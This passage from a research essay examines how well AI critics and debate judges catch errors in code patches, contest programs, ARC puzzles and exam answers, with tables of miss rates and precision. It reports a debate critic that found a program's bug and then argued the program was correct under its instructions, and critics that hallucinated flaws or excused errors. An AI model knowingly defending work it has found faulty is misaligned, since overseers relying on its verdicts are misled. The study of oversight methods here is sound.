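Two Claude models coded each review independently and a third settled many of their disagreements, again with no human check. These models may apply the same standard as the critics for what counts as a defect.

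### When the stricter tests ask for too much

Because the stricter tests draw on the official fix, they can require behavior that the bug report never mentions.

The password example shows how this can happen. The original request, Django's *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, proposes setting the password through the environment because this is simpler and more reliable. It doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers. A patch without the conversion meets the request, although it can fail on a numeric password that the official fix handles.

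Sometimes a stricter test contradicts the fix suggested in the bug report. Django's administration pages can show a "Save as new" button that copies a record. *"show_save_as_new" in admin can add without this permission* reports that users could see the button without permission to add records. The reporter proposed checking for that permission in addition to the existing check for permission to change records.

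One agent's patch required both permissions. Yu and colleagues present it as an example of fundamentally wrong logic, because the official fix replaced the old check and the stricter test expects the button to appear for a user who can add records but not change them. A Django maintainer had suggested in a later comment that checking only the add permission should be enough, but a critic that saw only the original report would have had good reason to accept the patch. These two examples may not be among the 90 patches in the experiment.

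Claude Opus 5.5 judged which failing tests went beyond the bug report. The table uses those judgments to group the wrong patches that each critic accepted. Opus was run as a critic at medium effort, and the other two critics at high effort.

| Does the report require the tested behavior? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus | Accepted by Sonnet | Accepted by Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
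| Unclear | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| No test failed, but an untested input breaks the patch | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Opus caught five of the six patches that broke a clear requirement. Many of the other missed errors may be sound acceptances.

Reclassifying the 32 disputed patches as correct would help the critics' scores in some ways but also hurt them, because the critics had rejected many of these patches. Opus at medium effort rejected 15, more than half of the 29 errors it was credited with detecting. If those 15 rejections were false alarms, its precision would fall from 65% to 31%. The strict tests may therefore exaggerate both how many errors the critics miss and how often their objections are right.

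The benefit of higher effort also becomes less certain when the 32 patches are left out. Opus missed 13 of the remaining 23 errors at low effort and 8 at high effort. The difference is still sizeable, but with so few patches it could be due to chance.

The figure of 32 is doubtful because it comes from a single pass by Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, which had seen the study's overall results. If Opus read bug reports the same way in that pass as it does when reviewing, it would tend to excuse its own decisions to accept patches. It also computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Shen develops a tool that relies on this kind of review, but the data and analysis code are public.

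There is better evidence that people overlook overly strict tests. Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests by hand and had to repair the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks. One test required a program's output to be at most 42 characters, a limit that the official fix happened to use. The original tests have similar faults. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers audited 138 tasks that an OpenAI model could not reliably solve and found that 35.5% had tests that enforced particular implementation details.

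Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for the same fault across the whole benchmark. They flagged 23% of tasks, those where both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. In one Django task, the bug report requires only that a date field not crash when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the exact output "0-0-0", so it fails a fix that returns the date as entered.

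They then had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches with the new tests, and 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some of the 61% may be incorrect patches that the looser tests accepted.

This study cannot settle the 32 disputed labels, because all the patches that the Claude critics reviewed had passed the original tests. But someone could apply the same method to the strengthened tests by removing any requirements missing from the bug report. If a disputed patch still failed, its label would be much more secure.

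### Remembering the official fix

Django's code is public, and the bugs in the experiment predate 2024, so a critic may have seen the official fixes in training. Shen and colleagues tested this for Opus by giving it only the bug report and asking it to write the official fix. Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not already appear in the report. For 38 of 67 bugs, it reproduced every such line.

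Such knowledge might be expected to help a critic notice where a patch departs from the fix. Instead, Opus accepted more wrong patches for the bugs whose fixes it remembered completely:

| Effort | Missed errors, fix fully recalled (28 patches) | Missed errors, fix partly recalled (26 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 54% |
| Medium | 64% | 27% |
| High | 57% | 31% |

A separate analysis of the reviews found the same association. Claude Opus 5.5 coders flagged 107 of the 270 Opus reviews because the reviewer's memory of the fix seemed decisive in the reasoning or appeared in the final explanation. The flagged reviews accepted 71% of the wrong patches they covered, compared with 46% for the rest.

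This may be because a critic that recognises the bug compares the patch with the fix it remembers and accepts a close resemblance without checking the patch's behavior. The bugs it remembers may also be harder to review for some other reason. The grouping is unstable too, as a second recall test moved 9 of the 67 bugs to the other group. A critic's missed-error rate could be quite different on private code, where it has no official fix to remember.

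## Proposer and critic debates on programming and logic puzzles

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the producer respond to the critic, unlike the Claude reviews, which ended with a verdict on each patch. One model writes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The two then argue in front of a weaker model, the judge, which decides whether the solution is correct.

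The researchers wanted to know whether a lab could use such rulings as training rewards for models stronger than the judge. A program can check the answer to every task they used, so their results also show how often the critic was right and what happened to its objections.

### The tasks and the five pairs of models

The programming tasks are 976 contest problems from CodeContests+, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle contains several pairs of grids filled with numbers that stand for colors. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

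| Task | Producer and critic | Judge | Solved by producer | Solved by judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% |
| ARC puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% |
| ARC puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% |

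A figure such as 122B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

The critic could read a program but not run it. It worked through the solution in writing and committed to a stance before two rounds of speeches. In each round the producer and critic wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other until the next round. The critic was free to agree, and it rejected between 18% and 33% of the solutions, depending on the pair.

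### How often the critics were right

Elasky and colleagues published each outcome as a percentage of all solutions, converted below to whole-number counts. The last column applies each critic's error rates to a producer that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Critic | Missed errors | False alarms | Rejection precision | Precision if 10% of work is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (ARC) | 10 of 45 (22%) | 1 of 75 (1%) | 35 of 36 (97%) | 87% |
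| Claude Opus 4.6 (ARC) | 24 of 47 (51%) | 2 of 72 (3%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (programming) | 70 of 257 (27%) | 34 of 719 (5%) | 187 of 221 (85%) | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120B (programming) | 170 of 318 (53%) | 29 of 664 (4%) | 148 of 177 (84%) | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 128 of 344 (37%) | 106 of 644 (16%) | 216 of 322 (67%) | 30% |

Every critic was right in most of its conflicts, but at a 10% error rate the smaller Qwen critic would be wrong in 70% of them. The figures for the ARC puzzles are based on very few false alarms. If Gemini had raised two instead of one, the share of conflicts in which it was right would fall from 87% to 76%.

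All five critics missed more errors than they raised false alarms, even though at least 60% of the solutions were correct, which gave them more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss an error. Jin and Chen's critics, which also only read the code, erred more often by raising false alarms. The models here are newer and wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and contest problems come with precise rules and sample inputs.

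The table doesn't reliably show which model is the better critic, because each model reviewed its own work. Opus may have missed more errors than Gemini because it is a worse critic of ARC puzzles, or because its own wrong grids were more convincing.

### Why the critics accepted so much wrong work

The critic's instructions favored acceptance. On the programming problems, the critic was instructed to agree with any reasonable solution, even one it would have written differently, and not to penalise the producer where the problem was ambiguous. A critic that is a copy of the producer may also miss the same errors.

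Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify the mistakes in samples of the transcripts. It attributed 85 to 100% of the critics' mistaken acceptances to *frame inheritance*, in which the critic adopts the producer's account of the problem and checks the solution against that account. No person checked the classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the published transcripts clearly show how frame inheritance happens.

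In one ARC puzzle, the producer had to extend a 10-by-10 pattern to a 20-by-20 grid and got 165 of the 400 cells wrong. It described the pattern as a fractal and placed an exact copy of the input in two corners. The critic adopted the fractal description but flagged the bottom-right copy as suspicious, because the worked example of the same size has no such copy. It could not work out what the corner should contain, so it dropped the objection and agreed with the grid, although it did not need the right answer to show that the grid was wrong. The judge took up the same point, found that the input appears only once in every worked example, and rejected the grid.

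On a programming problem called "Construct a tree", the critic found the error and defended the program anyway. The task gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The total is smallest when every other node is attached directly to the root, which gives one subtree of size n and n − 1 subtrees of size 1, for a total of 2n − 1. The program rejects only values of s below n, so given n = 3 and s = 3, it prints a tree whose total is 5.

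The critic initially held that the program had no bugs. While preparing its speech, it derived the 2n − 1 limit and saw that the program might wrongly accept n = 2 and s = 2. It then cited an instruction to "Always represent your position as correct" and wrote a speech supporting the program. The judge traced n = 3 and s = 3, rejected the program, and ruled that the critic was wrong.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a case in which debate worked because the critic pointed out the limit and gave a failing input. Based on the transcript, the critic deserves much less credit. The critic's reasoning appears in the record of its speech, and the other models could apparently read it, since the producer's next speech responds to concerns about boundary cases. The judge may have found the error because of reasoning that the critic had decided not to use.

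The program has a second fault, which no one in the debate mentioned. When it records which nodes can have children, it gives each one a number that is too high. For n = 3 and s = 6, it makes node 3 its own parent. The critic had traced the sample input n = 6 and s = 15 and reported the output as 1 1 2 3 4, but the printed program produces 1 1 3 3 5. Both are valid trees, so the critic's mistake did no harm on that input, but it hid the numbering fault because the critic had traced what the program should do instead of the printed code.

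### A misread grid and a dropped subtraction

False alarms were rarer on the ARC puzzles (1 to 3% of correct grids) than on the programming problems (4 to 16%). Elasky and colleagues think this is because an invented ARC rule has to fit several worked examples, whereas a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a reader who isn't running it. But no model reviewed both kinds of task, so the difference could also come from the models.

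The Opus critic raised only two false alarms on ARC puzzles, and the researchers published one of them, on puzzle 6e453dd6. The critic worked out the rule itself and predicted a row of the answer identical to the producer's. It then misread the producer's row, which contained only 6s. It reported a 7, a color that never appears in the worked outputs, and called the grid illegal. The critic had both versions of the row and could have caught the error by comparing them cell by cell.

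Claude Opus's review attributed 65 to 85% of false alarms on the programming problems to faulty traces, in which the critic makes a mistake while stepping through correct code. The published example is problem 391_C3, where the producer's program passed all ten tests. The program keeps a running count, subtracts from it at the end of each pass through a loop, and calculates a result once the count is low enough. In the first sample, the count falls from 3 to 1 and then to 0, and the program correctly prints 3.

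The Qwen critic left out the subtraction. In its trace the count stayed at 3, so the condition for calculating a result never held, and the critic concluded that the program would print −1. The other steps look careful, and a reader would have to compare the trace with the code line by line to notice the missing one.

In both cases, the critic hallucinated a flaw in material it had in full. Running the program on the sample input would have exposed the false trace.

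In both debates the producer corrected the critic's mistake. In the ARC debate it quoted the row again, and the critic repeated that the row contained a 7. In the programming debate it pointed to the missing subtraction, and the critic restated the same trace. The critic in "Construct a tree" was instructed not to abandon its position. If these two critics had the same instruction, their transcripts cannot show whether they would have withdrawn their objections if allowed to.

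### "Blocked Points": a right verdict for false reasons

Problem 392_A, "Blocked Points", concerns the points with whole-number coordinates on an infinite plane. A path moves one unit at a time, horizontally or vertically, and cannot pass through a blocked point. The task is to find the smallest number of points to block so that no path leads from a point within distance n of the origin to a point farther away.

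The sample answers for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 16. The producer, gpt-oss-120B, took these for powers of two. Its program prints 1 when n is 0. Otherwise it rounds n up to the nearest power of two and multiplies by 4. The correct formula for n ≥ 1 is 4·⌊√2·n⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The two rules agree on all three samples and part at the next value:

| n | Program prints | Correct answer |
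|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |

The answer for n = 4 can be checked by hand. The points inside the circle that have a neighbor outside it are (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 1), (4, 0) and their mirror images in the other quadrants, 20 in total. Blocking all of them closes every path. At least 20 points must be blocked, because each of these can be paired with a different neighbor outside the circle, such as (1, 3) with (1, 4) and (3, 1) with (4, 1), and every pair needs at least one blocked point. The program's answer of 16 is therefore wrong.

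The critic rejected the program and therefore won the conflict. Its objection was that the program multiplies n by 4 and would print 12 for n = 3, but the program contains no such calculation and prints 16. In its last speech, the critic added that the program prints 0 for n = 0, when it correctly prints 1. The critic also accepted the producer's power-of-two formula as correct. The program follows that formula, so a proper reading of the code would have left the critic no reason to object.

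The judge, gpt-oss-20B, correctly identified that the critic had misdescribed the code, then accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Its table of checks lists 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer for n = 10. The correct answer is 56, so the judge had calculated the expected value with the producer's formula. By the end, all three models had endorsed the same wrong formula, and only the critic had reached the right verdict, because it misread the code.

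Elasky and colleagues describe the case differently. They say that the program's formula is right for every n ≥ 1 but the code lacks a line for n = 0, that the critic correctly pointed this out, and that the judge invented the missing line to dismiss the objection. This is their main example of a judge ignoring a sound objection. However, the printed program contains that line, and its formula is wrong. Based on the printed code, the judge was right to dismiss the critic's reasons but wrong to treat their failure as evidence that the program was correct.

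The study scores only the critics' verdicts, so it does not show how many of their other correct rejections rest on false reasons. Claude Opus's review found that the critics showed their own working in 95 to 100% of the correct verdicts it covered. But that working can be wrong, as in "Blocked Points", where the critic traced a nonexistent program step by step. Mahmud's audit of circuit reviews suggests that correct rejections based on false reasons are a small minority for most models.

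### What the argument added

Elasky and colleagues compared how well the judge ruled when it saw the solution alone, the solution with speeches from the producer defending it (known as *consultancy*), the solution with the critic's opening statement, or the full debate.

They scored the judge by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. It penalises a judge that accepts everything. Such a judge would rule correctly on 61% of the Opus solutions, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38. The scores below come from the June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?*

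| Producer and judge | Solution alone | Producer's defense | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

In the first three pairs the critic helped a lot, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18% of all solutions under consultancy to 8% under full debate for Gemini, from 28% to 19% for Opus, and from 16% to 9% for the larger Qwen pair. The judges also filtered out some false alarms. Gemini's judge rejected no correct grid in full debate, so it must have overruled its critic's one false alarm.

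The speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same ruling with and without them on 94 to 99% of problems. They changed the most rulings in the smallest Qwen pair, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the judge was no more accurate overall.

The design may have limited how much a judge could learn from rebuttals, because a critic that has to defend its first position cannot concede. The researchers also caution that later speeches might be more useful if models were trained on them, which the study did not test.

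The critic's opening can help only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic misjudged 20% of solutions, while the judge misjudged 17% when it saw only the solution, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic. All five producers were better at checking solutions than writing them, so that advantage alone is not enough to make the critic's opening helpful.

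Another test with the larger Qwen pair supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, making the judge as strong as the critic. The judge's score on the solution alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while its score with the critic's opening stayed at 0.85. The critic's contribution shrank from 0.19 to 0.05.

Changing the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the producer and verify everything independently. A simpler prompt without those demands raised the 35B judge's score from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the solution, so part of debate's apparent advantage came from a prompt that made the judge worse on its own. The demanding prompt may have encouraged the judge to invent faults. On a problem called "Two Teams", both debaters correctly said the program worked, but the judge reported that one line would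 overwrite the end of a list, which the line just above it prevents.

A second condition, which Elasky and colleagues first proposed, is that the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. In the three pairs that benefited, Claude Opus's review found independent checking in 78 to 100% of the judge's correct rulings. In the gpt-oss pair, the share dropped from 82% under consultancy to 31% in full debate.

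The June revision casts doubt on how much the checking mattered. It compares the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases the judge ruled on correctly, when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong.

| Producer and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

A judge that copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, so these judges resisted a mistaken critic about half the time. But the larger Qwen pair had the largest drop, even though its judge supposedly checked claims in nearly every correct ruling. *When does debate help a weak judge?* now concludes that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of what the critic told them. Some of the drop would have happened even without rubber stamping, because the problems a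 critic gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too.

If the judge mostly follows the critic, adding a judge does little to settle which model is right when the proposer and critic disagree. A team that trusts the judge's ruling is still relying largely on the critic's accuracy.

The revision also adds mathematics problems with a single final answer. Debate again beat consultancy for the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairs. For gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.75 both with full debate and with the solution alone, but adding only the producer's defense lowered the judge's score to 0.68. Comparing debate only with consultancy can therefore make a critic look useful when the judge would have done equally well without arguments.

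### Faulty tests in BigCodeBench

An earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako (February 2026) reached mostly negative conclusions about debate. Its programming tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python exercises. In one version, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution and argued about both, and the smaller GPT-5-nano judged the solutions. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after one-sided speeches and 30% when it saw only the solutions.

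Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges, who saw two confident debaters and assumed that at least one was right. They also noticed that the debaters' disagreements often exposed mistakes in the exercises. They counted 171 exercises with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous descriptions, and found that fixing these problems raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points.

In the later study, Elasky and colleagues put all 1,140 exercises through a fuller audit. Models read each debate alongside the description, tests and official solution, and flagged at least one problem in 646 exercises, or 57%. The most common were ambiguous descriptions (552), tests that crash or demand something impossible (358) and tests so weak that a trivial program passes (243). Some faults guarantee that the scoring goes wrong:

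- Exercise 120 asks for a series of dates that includes both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. The test expects nine.
- In exercise 258, the test file never defines a constant that the description tells the program to use. Every program that relies on the constant crashes.
- Exercise 939 expects three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows.

Faults like these can make a critic look right or wrong by accident. On exercise 258, a critic that accepts a sound program is marked as missing an error, while one that objects to the variable names is marked as correct. When the tests are too weak to catch a real bug, a critic that finds it is marked as raising a false alarm.

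Broken tests could also explain part of the 90% figure. If both debaters wrote correct programs but a faulty test failed them, a judge that accepted both would be recorded as accepting two wrong solutions. The later study attributes the high rate to faulty tests and unclear descriptions rather than to debate itself. The published figures do not separate this explanation from the earlier one about credulous judges, and both may be partly true.

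The audit's results are uncertain. It found more than twice as many ambiguous descriptions and broken tests as the first count did on the same exercises, so the totals depend heavily on who checks and how strictly. Models did most of the auditing, and the researchers checked the main step against a stronger model on only five debates. However, the audit independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported publicly.

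Repairing an exercise can also change which side was right. For exercise 120, the auditors kept the test and rewrote the description to ask for nine entries. A program that returned ten satisfied the original description but fails the new one, so a critic that rejected it would have been wrong before the repair and right afterwards. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists BigCodeBench among the collections that the researchers abandoned because of poor labels, and none of the paper's main results rely on it.

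## Fifteen models checking one another's answers

In the debate experiments, each critic reviewed only its own model's solutions, so a high missed-error rate could mean either a weak critic or a convincing producer. Zhou and colleagues separated these explanations by having 15 models each judge answers from all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was GPT-4o. All of them are now old, and current models would probably score better, but the results are still useful for showing how a critic's errors change with the problem, the producer and the critic's own ability.

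### The experiment

The problems came from 12 benchmarks in three domains:

- 2,347 mathematics problems, from school word problems to olympiad questions
- 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, with up to ten options each
- 901 reasoning questions, mostly with three or four options, on logic, short passages and graduate-level science

Every model attempted each problem 64 times. The average success rate across all the models measured the problem's difficulty. Each critic then judged eight answers per problem from each producer, writing an explanation before its verdict.

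An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key, whatever the reasoning behind it.

### False alarms on hard problems

In all three domains, critics rejected more correct answers as the problems became harder. One critic in the study by Zhou and colleagues rejected 0.6% of the correct answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. Detection rates showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

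Critics often work out their own answer and compare it with the producer's, which may explain the false alarms. On a hard problem, the critic's answer is more likely to be wrong, and the critic then rejects a correct answer because the two don't match.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a color. Returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right. GPT-4o also counted two working choices out of six, but then ruled out all but one specific ball and gave the answer as 1/5. That answer did not follow from its own argument, since one ball out of six would give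 1/6.

Another false alarm arose from how the critic read the task. The premises state that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and the question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key lists "Uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal being both. Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected it in favor of "No", which is true of real platypuses but does not follow from the premises.

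A higher false-alarm rate does not always mean that the critic is wrong in more conflicts, because producers also make more errors on hard problems. The table applies the two false-alarm rates above to 1,000 answers, using assumed error rates for the producers and assuming that the critic catches 60% of errors in both cases.

| Problems and producer | Producer's error rate | Detected errors | False alarms | Rejection precision |
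|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter, typical producer | 2% | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| Hardest quarter, typical producer | 70% | 420 | 147 | 74% |
| Hardest quarter, much stronger producer | 20% | 120 | 392 | 23% |

With a typical producer, the critic's precision is similar on easy and hard problems. Its objections are least reliable when a problem is hard for most models but not for the producer.

### Why critics miss the errors of stronger producers

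Strong and weak producers get different problems wrong, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the producer with that of the problem. To measure detection rates, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every producer had answered wrongly at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each producer. To measure false alarms, they did the same with correct answers.

Nearly every critic caught a smaller share of errors as the producers became stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Producer strength had a much smaller effect on how critics judged correct answers. They mostly accepted more than 70% of them, and close to 100% of those from the strongest producers. Saunders and colleagues had seen a similar drop in error detection with summaries.

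Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that weak producers often contradict themselves, which a critic can notice without solving the problem. In one case, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama 3.1 8B correctly noted that the sum is odd when exactly one person picks 2, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer.

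A stronger producer is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. For instance, it might assume that the two people cannot pick the same prime. The sum would then be even only if both numbers were odd, which has probability 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3. The correct answer is 13/18. Because each later step follows from the one before, a critic would have to question the first assumption to find the error, and it may well make the same assumption itself.

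Mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the drop in detection. When a key is wrong, strong producers are the most likely to give the true answer and have it marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of a model's answers marked wrong were correct. If that were also true of Qwen3-32B, and the critic rejected 5% of those correct answers, the real detection rate would be 19% instead of 17%. About four-fifths of the answers marked wrong would have to be correct to explain the whole drop from 68%.

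The critic and the stronger producer are both Qwen models, so shared blind spots could also contribute to this particular drop. *Beyond Solving*, a study of 37 models, notes that earlier work seldom examined how the critic's model family relates to the producer's. But Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all critics, including those from other families.

The pattern also held for a larger critic, Qwen3-235B, on mathematics. It held for Qwen2.5-72B both when the researchers told it to solve the problem first and when they told it to grade the solution step by step.

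Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict were also worse at detecting errors from stronger producers, though their detection rates seem to have fallen less steeply than those of the other critics. Unlike the others, they caught more errors on easier problems. Long reasoning may help a critic find errors when it can solve the problem reliably.

### The combined effect on precision

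Fewer and subtler errors both lower rejection precision, but a stronger producer also triggers fewer false alarms, which raises it.

The table changes these three things one at a time for 1,000 mathematics answers, with Qwen2.5-72B as the critic. It starts with Llama 3.1 8B as the producer and ends with Qwen3-32B. The detection rates are measured, but the error rates and false-alarm rates are assumed. The false-alarm rates fit the range that Zhou and colleagues report.

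| Producer | Error rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detected errors | False alarms | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 68% | 15% | 340 | 75 | 82% |
| Fewer errors | 20% | 68% | 15% | 136 | 120 | 53% |
| Errors also harder to catch | 20% | 17% | 15% | 34 | 120 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B, with fewer false alarms too | 20% | 17% | 3% | 34 | 24 | 59% |

In this example, the drop in false alarms outweighs the loss of detection, so precision falls overall because the producer errs less often. The final figure depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. The critic would be right in 81% of conflicts if that rate were 1%, and in 46% if it were 5%.

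If Qwen3-32B erred on only 5% of the problems and the other rates stayed at 17% and 3%, precision would be 23%.

The critic's approval also becomes less informative when the producer is stronger. The critic misses 160 of the 500 errors made by Llama, the weaker producer, and 166 of the 200 made by Qwen3-32B, the stronger one. Among the answers it approves, 73% of Llama's are correct, compared with 50% of all Llama's answers. For Qwen3-32B, the share rises only from 80% to 82%.

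Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used critics to filter answers. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o rejected some of each model's answers, the gap among the remaining answers was 2.5 points. The filter helped the weaker producer more because its errors were easier to catch.

### When a better problem solver is a better critic

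Overall, models that solved more problems were also better critics. Zhou and colleagues measured how well a model critiqued by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted. A critic that guesses at random scores 0.5.

The benefit of greater ability depends on how hard the problems are. The table gives approximate examples from mathematics.

| Average success rate of all models | Critic | Share it can solve itself | Balanced accuracy |
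|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 0.70 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 0.70 |
| 40–50% | A mid-ranked model | 50% | 0.70 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 0.75 |

Solving more of the harder problems did not make Qwen3-32B a better critic of answers to them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even a model with a 60% success rate cannot judge such problems reliably. On problems of medium difficulty, critics improved steadily with problem-solving ability. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. A critic that can solve a problem may therefore still miss a subtle error in another model's answer.

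Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between a critic's missed errors and its rejections of correct work. A score of 0.70 could mean that the critic catches 50% of errors and rejects 10% of correct work, or that it catches 90% and rejects 50%. If the producer errs 10% of the time, the first critic would be right in 36% of conflicts and the second in 17%.

On the hardest reasoning questions, critics did worse than random guessing. This can happen when a critic judges an answer by comparing it with its own and the question has few options. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. If the critic and producer choose at random between the two wrong options when the producer is also wrong, they disagree half the time, so the critic catches half the errors. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.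 If the producer is right half the time, the critic is right to reject the producer's answer in only a third of conflicts.

More options make accidental agreement rarer, so with ten options the same critic would reject about 89% of wrong answers, but it would still reject every correct one. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 0.5 only in the reasoning domain, not in knowledge questions or in mathematics, where answers are open-ended.

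Using a stronger critic helped most with weak or average producers on problems of medium difficulty. With Qwen2.5-72B as the producer, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B. On reasoning questions, both critics caught fewer than half of the producer's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had a slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers. Among the Claude code reviewers, a smaller model also caught more errors than a larger one when Haiku ran at high effort and Opus at low effort.

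### High agreement with a stronger model

A later study, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that even weak models are reliable critics. Eight models wrote mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then judged both the answers and the critiques.

| Model | Own answers correct | Critiques GPT-5.4 agreed with | Critique F1 |
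|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.981 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.7% | 94.6% | 0.972 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% | 0.957 |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% | 0.938 |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% | 0.961 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 95.3% | 0.976 |

Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. The table supports this for the four weaker models, but the four stronger ones scored lower as critics than as problem solvers. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also found, across several benchmarks and model families, that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks.

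Agreement also differs from rejection precision because it normally includes answers the critic rightly accepted. When most answers are correct, these cases dominate. The example critic from the first section catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct work. If the producer errs 10% of the time, that critic would judge 89% of answers correctly but still be wrong in 53% of conflicts.

The F1 scores show that the cases behind these agreement rates were heavily skewed toward either acceptances or rejections. F1 counts only one kind of agreement, either shared acceptances or shared rejections, and comparing it with the overall agreement rate implies that the other kind made up at most about 6% of any model's cases. If nearly all the verdicts were rejections, the agreement rates are close to rejection precision but reveal little about missed errors. If nearly all were acceptances, the rates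 reveal little about conflicts. Marro and colleagues' description fits either reading, although the word "critiques" suggests rejections.

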